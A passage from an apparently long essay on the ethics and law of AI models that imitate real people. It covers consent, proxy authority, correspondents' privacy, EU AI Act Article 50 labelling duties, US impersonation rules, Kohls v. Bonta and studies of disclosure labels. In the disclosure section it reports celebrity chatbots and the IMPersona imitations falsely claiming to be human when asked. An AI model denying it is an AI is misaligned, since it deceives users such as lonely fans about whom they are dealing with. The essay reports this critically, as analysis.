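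The third premise is the weakest, because consent also protects a person's livelihood. Suppose Hale advises ten councils a year for £6,000 each, and the perfect model answers the same questions for £600. If seven councils switch, she loses £42,000 and the company gains £4,200, although nobody has been told anything false. Improving the model makes her losses worse, since its mistakes were one reason for councils to keep hiring her.

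Another economist could read all of Hale's essays, learn to reason as she does and charge less, without needing her permission. The developer could argue that its own competition with Hale is no different, but the company uses her name to win clients, while the economist would have to win them under a different name and answer for the advice. If the company removed every sign of her identity, including her name, and sold the same answers as those of an anonymous transport adviser, this objection would be much weaker. The remaining dispute would mostly be about training on her work.

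Kirkpatrick also argues that using someone's identity without permission can be wrong even when it harms nobody, as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without damaging anything. The central example is a sexual deepfake that its maker keeps private and that nobody else, including the person shown, can ever discover. Kirkpatrick thinks most people would still call this wrong, but concedes that some see only a technological extension of fantasy and that the two sides have reached a stalemate. The argument concerns faces, voices and other biometric features, and it is harder to apply to prose because people have always been free to write in one another's style. For a written persona, the arguments from authority and livelihood are stronger, and they are enough to refute the third premise for a product sold under Hale's name.

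### Private, scholarly and critical use

These arguments are weaker when nobody sells the output or presents it as the source's own. A student who asks a chatbot how Hale would criticise her essay takes no client from Hale and knows that Hale has not read it. She could have made the same guess herself from Hale's books.

Young, who proposes a "Right Not to Be Simulated", would still say that the student needs some justification. Young considers a simulation that someone uses once in private and then deletes, without the person imitated ever finding out. In Young's view, this differs from imagining the person because it puts their identity into something outside the user's head that can respond. But Young accepts that the claim against such use may be very weak and easily outweighed by other interests. For an ordinary question about an essay, it is hard to see what consent would protect. Enforcing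 a consent requirement would also mean inspecting private conversations, which would harm privacy more than the student does.

Some private uses are less innocent. Kozlovski and Makhortykh mention someone who builds a duplicate of a former partner to keep some connection with them, and Ricky Ma, who made a humanoid robot of Scarlett Johansson. A model of a former partner would probably draw on messages sent in confidence, and its user may then treat the real person according to what the imitation said. Sexual simulations are the clearest candidates for requiring consent even in private, for the reasons Kirkpatrick gives.

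Scholars need some freedom to work without permission because a consent rule would limit them to subjects who like the idea of being studied. The researchers who built the Dennett model worked closely with him out of caution. But Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, allow that training on an author's work without permission may sometimes be acceptable. They leave open whether a researcher who has bought an author's books may fine-tune a model on them and publish what it writes. Fine-tuning and publishing deserve different answers, because training a model to measure how well it predicts Hale poses little risk to her, whereas publishing its output could lead people to quote invented passages as hers.

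To judge criticism, Young would ask whether the work is presented as fiction or commentary, whether it attributes the generated words to the person, and whether restricting it would unduly interfere with expression. The model that shows that Hale's principles would make ambulances pay does well on all three if its maker says whose argument it is.

General chatbots complicate consent because the same program serves the student, the critic and the company selling advice. Its developer cannot ask Hale's permission every time someone types her name, and blocking the name altogether would stop the student as well as the impostor. Young divides responsibility among users, who answer for the simulations they create; platforms, which decide what proof of authorisation to demand and how people can contest imitations of themselves; and developers, who decide what the software makes easy. A sensible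 rule would let users ask privately about a public figure's views but require evidence of consent before anyone publishes a reusable persona under a living person's name, with an exception for labelled satire and commentary.

### When an authorised persona is wrong

Suppose Hale has licensed "Ask Ruth Hale" to answer questions about road charges, parking and buses. A council asks how to save money, and the model recommends scrapping free bus passes for pensioners, a benefit Hale has defended for years. The company has not broken the licence by answering, because the question was within the agreed topics.

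Hale has not said this in the sense that matters for quotation. Whether she is responsible for it depends on what she told people the model was. Sweeney, following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, calls something a full proxy only if it both represents a person and can act in that person's place. A full proxy's acts count as the person's own, within limits. If Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting and John starts a fight, Bill is responsible for the vote but not for the fight.

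If Hale told councils to treat the model's answers as hers, she is in Bill's position, and the advice about bus passes is like a vote that John cast the wrong way. She can withdraw the advice, but she can't deny any responsibility to a council that relied on it. If she only licensed her name to a product whose answers are labelled as software's estimates of her views, she never gave it the power to speak for her and can disown the answer immediately.

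Sweeney thinks the first arrangement is dangerous because an avatar will sometimes have to act when the person's wishes are unknown. Human proxies have the same problem. Someone making medical decisions for an unconscious friend may never have discussed organ donation with her, and must rely on what else they know about her. But human proxies know roughly where their authority ends from custom. No such customs exist yet for persona models, so Hale's contract would have to set the limits explicitly.

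The Dennett project shows that a person can permit publication of a model's answers without adopting them as their own views. Strasser and colleagues wrote that people should normally be told that even the best such model is only a model, whose answers will sometimes differ greatly from the author's. With Dennett's permission, they printed four answers the model gave when asked what he would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, roughly the felt quality of experience. Two leaned towards yes and two towards no. The researchers explained that all four missed his likely reply, which was that AI could be conscious in principle but that the term "phenomenal consciousness" is misleading. Nobody could fairly quote any of the four as Dennett's view, because the model was asked for a prediction and the researchers printed their criticism beside its answers.

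No researcher checks each answer a commercial persona gives, so somebody has to correct a wrong answer afterwards. The company should do this, because it controls the model and has the records of who received the advice. Once Hale reports the error, the company should stop the model from repeating it, find the other customers who got similar advice, and send them a correction that she has approved. Her licence should let her suspend the model if the company delays, because otherwise the model could keep giving the answer after she had publicly disowned it.

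Her right to disown what the model says has limits too. If she knows that the model keeps criticising bus passes and she still collects her share of the subscriptions, councils may reasonably doubt that her objections are sincere. She also cannot claim the model's successful advice as her own while blaming the software for advice that fails.

Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting a personal model act alone only when little is at stake, and requiring human approval for financial commitments or legally binding decisions. They add that a separate program must enforce these limits by checking what the model is about to do, because users can find ways around instructions in the prompt. Hale's model, for example, could answer routine questions about bus timetables on its own but hold back any recommendation to end a service until she has read it.

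### Other people's messages

A source can agree to the use of her own words, but her archive also contains other people's. Wellyanto and colleagues' model of their lead author drew on conversations with 2,949 people, who had not explicitly consented. The lead author had written only 38.9% of the messages. The archive included exchanges with former romantic partners and confidences from friends, some of whom had since died.

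The researchers kept these messages because a reply often makes sense only beside the message it answers. Only the lead author read the originals, which never left his own device. He removed sensitive conversations by hand and replaced names with codes before uploading the rest to the search system. During the games, a facilitator could stop a chat if the model revealed something about a third party, but this never happened. The researchers destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. A company that wants to keep a persona running for years could not do the same, and hiring a person to watch every conversation would be expensive.

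European data protection law may not protect correspondents when someone loads their old messages into a private assistant, because it does not apply to purely personal or household activity. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption leaves such use unregulated without giving permission for it, and that it is unlikely to cover research. It is even less likely to cover a commercial persona.

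The problem now arises outside experiments. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected mainly on behalf of the user's correspondents, who are not notified and cannot opt out when the user connects their shared history. Wellyanto and colleagues propose putting the controls in the messaging service, which could notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later. OpenAI's plugin reads a copy of the messages stored on the user's computer, so the messaging service could not do any of this.

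They leave open whether the default should be opt-in or opt-out. Opt-in respects people more, but nobody can get consent from correspondents who have died or changed their numbers. The right default can depend on the use. For a private search of one's own messages, it may be enough to notify correspondents and make refusing easy, since the user could already read all the messages. A persona that talks to strangers should not use other people's messages without their agreement. Tinder and Hinge give users who download their data only the messages they sent, and a developer could apply the same filter to everything else. The model would lose some context, and even a filtered archive can reveal a correspondent's secret if the source repeated it in her reply. Hale's own replies to council officials who wrote to her in confidence would therefore have to be left out too.

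## Disclosure: what the audience must be told

Ruth Hale may have negotiated a careful licence for "Ask Ruth Hale", but the council officers who read its answers have never seen that licence. They need to know whether a machine produced the words, whether Hale said them, whether she agreed to the product, and how closely the model has matched her in tests. An "AI-generated" label covers only the first of these. Three cases could all truthfully carry that label and still differ on the other points.

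| | Did a machine produce it? | Did the source say the words? | Did the source agree? | Has anyone checked the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Republican video of Chuck Schumer | Yes: the face, voice and performance | Yes, once, to a news site | No | The sentence is on record, but the delivery is invented |
| DonBot, the stand-in for Don Beyer | Yes | No, apart from phrases taken from his websites | No | A television station checked some answers |
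| The Daniel Dennett model | Yes | No | Yes | Dennett reviewed the answers himself |

Readers will guess at whatever the label leaves out. Most people would expect a company that sells advice under a living expert's name to have asked the expert, so if the label doesn't mention consent, they will probably assume she gave it.

### A label for "Ask Ruth Hale"

A full label needs two parts, because few people will read a long notice every time. A short line would appear above every answer:

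> Software's estimate of Ruth Hale's view. She did not write or check this answer.

The rest would appear when an officer first opens the product, and stay one click away after that:

> "Ask Ruth Hale" is an AI model built from Ruth Hale's published articles and lectures up to the end of 2025. She has licensed it to answer council officials' questions about road charges, parking and buses until June 2028, and she receives a share of the subscriptions. Its answers do not commit her to anything. In June 2026 an independent tester put 100 questions to Hale and to the model. The model matched her position on 56, got it wrong on 10, invented a position on 4 where she has none, and declined to answer 30. We ask you not to quote these answers as Hale's words. If you report an error, we will correct it and tell other customers who received similar advice.

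The test results are the part a company could most easily distort. The company could truthfully advertise the same result as "80% accurate" by counting only the 70 questions the model answered.

The product's name undermines the short disclosure line because it suggests to officers that they are asking Hale. In the Alan Clark case, a line naming the real writer failed because the heading and photograph above it suggested that the writer was Clark. "The Ruth Hale model" would be a less misleading name.

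A company without a licence would have to replace the sentence about consent with "Ruth Hale has not agreed to this product". A satirist wouldn't mind printing that, but a company selling advice would be reluctant to, because customers would ask why she hadn't agreed.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, contains the broadest disclosure rules now in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads them, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. Four of the duties in Article 50 matter for persona models. (Another concerns software that detects emotions or sorts people by their physical features.)

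| Duty | Who must comply | What they must do | Does it reach a text-only persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, Article 50(1) | The provider, which offers the system under its own name | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Yes |
| Marking, Article 50(2) | The provider | Put a machine-readable mark in the output and offer a way to detect it | Yes |
| Deepfakes, Article 50(4) | The deployer, which uses the system professionally | Add a label that people can see or hear | No |
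| Public-interest text, Article 50(4) | The deployer | Add a label that people can see or hear | Only if someone publishes the text without proper human review |

The notice must reach users by the start of their first exchange. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders where users are more likely to be misled or to become attached, as with financial advice or AI companions. A provider can omit the notice only if an average user would be almost certain they were dealing with a machine. This exception will seldom cover a written imitation of a real person, since it is meant to sound like that person.

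The guidelines require more of AI agents, which write to people, make bookings or negotiate on someone's behalf. An agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a model of Hale emailed a bus company, it would have to disclose whether it was acting for her or for the firm that built it. This is the closest Article 50 comes to requiring that the audience be told whether the source agreed.

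Marks are mainly for software to read. A provider can use a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content), metadata, or a combination of techniques. The European Commission expressly applies the marking duty to digital twins of people, in text as well as in sound and pictures. Correcting grammar does not trigger the duty, but rewriting that changes a text's meaning or style does. Grammarly's ready-made scene about the fictional patient Laura would therefore need a mark if the company offered it in the EU today. But the mark only has to record that the text is artificial, so a reader who checked it would not learn whose advice the software had imitated.

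The deepfake rule covers only images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It could therefore cover a clone of Hale's voice reading an answer aloud, but not the same answer shown as text. Makers of evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity have no duty to label them, even if they post them on social media.

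The last duty applies to text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. An answer that only the person who asked can see is not published. A council officer who pasted the model's explanation of a new road charge into the council's website would be publishing it and would have to label it, unless the council used the exception for human review. To use that exception, someone with relevant knowledge must check the substance, including the facts, and a named person or body must take editorial responsibility. A spelling check is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if an AI model makes substantive changes after the review.

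This exception makes sense for ordinary writing with AI, because an editor takes responsibility for the text, but it works less well for persona models. An editor could verify every figure in a column that a model wrote under the name "Ruth Hale" and publish it without an AI label, even though Hale had never seen it. A careful editor would also check the byline, but the guidelines do not mention bylines. Hale would have to rely on other laws, such as the German right of personality.

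Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change that date. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

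A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical steps for marking and labelling. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. The Commission said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after they had been translated into all the EU's languages and formally adopted.

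### Persona models that deny being AI

A notice at the start of a conversation does little good if the model later contradicts it. Meta's celebrity bots often insisted that they were the real stars, and the imitations of friends in the *IMPersona* experiment stayed in character when judges asked whether they were AI. Such denials are predictable. Instructing a model to answer as Taylor Swift makes it more likely to answer as a human would, and in its training text, people who are asked whether they are human say yes.

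The European Commission now expects providers to prevent this. Their systems must disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks what they are or the conversation suggests that the user is confused. The guidelines make no exception for role-play, so a fan who asks as part of a game would also be told, which would interrupt the game. That is a small harm compared with letting a lonely fan believe that Swift has invited them to meet. The company that provides the system is responsible for disclosure, so Meta could not avoid this duty by pointing out that a user had created the character.

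A developer can meet the requirement with a separate program that detects such questions and replies outside the character. It would have to recognise many versions of the question, including "Is this really you?" and "Can I ring you tomorrow?" The reply should also include more than the law requires. An officer told only "I am an AI" could still believe that Hale was supervising the conversation, so a better reply is "I am software, and Ruth Hale has not seen this conversation."

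### The US rule on impersonation

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 50. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, but it doesn't cover impersonating individuals. When the FTC finalised that rule in early 2024, it proposed extending it to individuals, citing a surge in complaints about impersonation fraud and the threat from AI deepfakes. The proposal, set out in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would also have extended liability beyond the impersonators.

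The consumer group TINA.org supported the extension with examples of celebrity scams, fake dating profiles and companies that used people's pictures to sell goods. Its page *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* records an informal hearing on 17 January 2025. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the extension since then. Hale might be able to use the existing rule if she advised councils through a company and a chatbot claimed to speak for that company, but not if the chatbot claimed only to be her. The FTC can still use its general powers against deceptive business practices to act against a company that falsely tells customers she has approved a product.

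### Kohls v. Bonta

California required political satirists to label deepfakes until a federal court blocked the requirement. A 2024 law, AB 2839, prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and visual content about elections. This included realistic fakes of candidates doing or saying things they had not, if likely to harm the candidates' reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received such content could sue, even if it had not harmed them. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents some of the challengers, the label had to state that the content "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The lettering had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen.

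Christopher Kohls, who had made a spoof campaign video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist. Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down completely in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Mendez first noted that the law singled out speech about elections, punished fakes that hurt candidates but not fakes that flattered them, and let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves. American courts uphold a law that singles out speech in this way only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and mentioned the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting.

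The law failed because California had less restrictive options. The district court pointed out that people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could also have limited the law to false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only injured candidates to sue. California's expert replied that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter them, but the challengers produced evidence that crowd-sourced notes on social media were already flagging false posts. Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

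Requiring a label did not make the law constitutional, because the Constitution also limits the government's power to make people speak. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", in a passage quoted by AEI, an American think tank. On a phone, the required text could fill the whole screen, leaving no room for the satire.

The ruling is right about this label. Its reasoning about other remedies is less convincing, because a candidate who sues for defamation probably won't get a judgment until long after the election. California appealed in September 2025. The case was still pending in March 2026, when two free-speech groups filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) in support of the satirists.

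The maker of "Ask Ruth Hale" could not rely much on *Kohls* to challenge a labelling law. The product gives paid advice about bus lanes, so a notice above it would not spoil a joke. American courts also generally give governments more freedom to require factual disclosures from businesses than from political speakers.

### Whether labels work

In the *Question Time* study, in which people found invented answers more authentic than real ones, Herbold and colleagues also asked participants about the use of AI in public debates. Over 85% thought that speakers should disclose it and share information about how the AI was developed. Participants were split roughly equally between supporting, opposing and being undecided about regulating AI in general. More than 90% kept their opinions after learning that AI had written some of the answers they had just rated. The survey does not show whether disclosure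 changes how people judge what they read.

Warning viewers that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that the video was fake. Most participants who received an explicit warning still relied on the confession when asked about the person's guilt, including people who believed the warning.

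Some participants may have assumed the video was relevant to the case because they were shown it, so the effect could be weaker outside a laboratory. But the finding fits the Schumer video well, because a viewer who reads the "AI GENERATED" mark can know that Schumer never gloated on camera and still think of him as someone who gloats.

Labels on text have been no more effective at reducing persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people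 changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was.

This result is less worrying than the one about confessions. A policy argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so readers had no strong reason to discount it, whereas a confession is evidence only if the person really made it. Advice from a persona model falls between the two. An officer can judge the reasoning in an answer about bus lanes, but also gives the answer extra weight because it seems to come from Hale. A label ought to reduce that extra weight.

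Neither experiment tested this, because neither used a written imitation of a named expert. A suitable test would give officers the same advice under different labels, including "AI-generated" and the full label above, and measure how much they relied on it. If the full label made no difference, companies would need to change the product itself, for example by removing Hale's name from answers on topics where the model often gets her wrong.

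### Labels that get lost in copying

Even an effective label protects only the people who see it. Suppose an officer copies two sentences from "Ask Ruth Hale" into a report and writes "Ruth Hale advises" in front of them. A councillor quotes the report in a speech, and a local newspaper prints the quotation. Nobody needs to have lied, but the newspaper's readers now see an invented quotation with no label.

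Machine-readable marks don't solve this problem. Metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies the words out of the file. A watermark in the choice of words can survive copying, but it needs a fairly long passage, and paraphrasing can destroy it. The European Commission "strongly" encourages online platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require this of platforms that only pass on other people's content.

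Detecting AI text without a mark is not reliable enough either. The classifier that Herbold and colleagues tried on the *Question Time* answers was right 89% of the time. Suppose that it did equally well on real and invented statements, and that a newspaper checked 1,000 statements, of which 100 were invented:

invented statements flagged = 100 × 0.89 = 89

real statements flagged = 900 × 0.11 = 99

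More than half of the flagged statements would be real. A newspaper would do better to ask Hale.

The developer can make the disclosure less likely to be lost by putting it in the sentence itself. Instead of "I would charge drivers only once the buses are frequent", the model could write "Hale's published work suggests that she would charge drivers only once the buses are frequent". Anyone who copies that sentence also copies the disclosure, and the new wording is a prediction rather than a false quotation. The product would feel less like a conversation with Hale, which some customers would regret, but an officer who needs advice on bus lanes would get the same advice.

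### Whether a clear label is enough

Some people would argue that a clear label is all the law should require. If every officer knows that software, not Hale, wrote the answer, and how often the model gets her wrong, nobody has been deceived. Requiring her consent as well could let her block criticism of her ideas. Labels also leave the audience free to ignore a model they don't trust.

This argument is right for satire, commentary and teaching, and obvious satire may not even need the label. It fails for products that compete with the person they imitate, because councils that know what they are buying can still drop Hale for a cheaper model sold under her name.

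The law mostly treats disclosure and permission as separate. A disclaimer does not replace consent under New York's statute, and it would not under the NO FAKES Act. The European Commission states that labeling a deepfake does not make unlawful content lawful, and that the deepfake's maker must still respect data protection and people's rights over their image and voice.

Consent can't replace a label either. Hale can waive only her own objections to the product, not an officer's objection to being misled. If she told the company to remove the line above each answer because it was hurting sales, she would be helping to deceive the councils, and her signature on the licence would make that worse.
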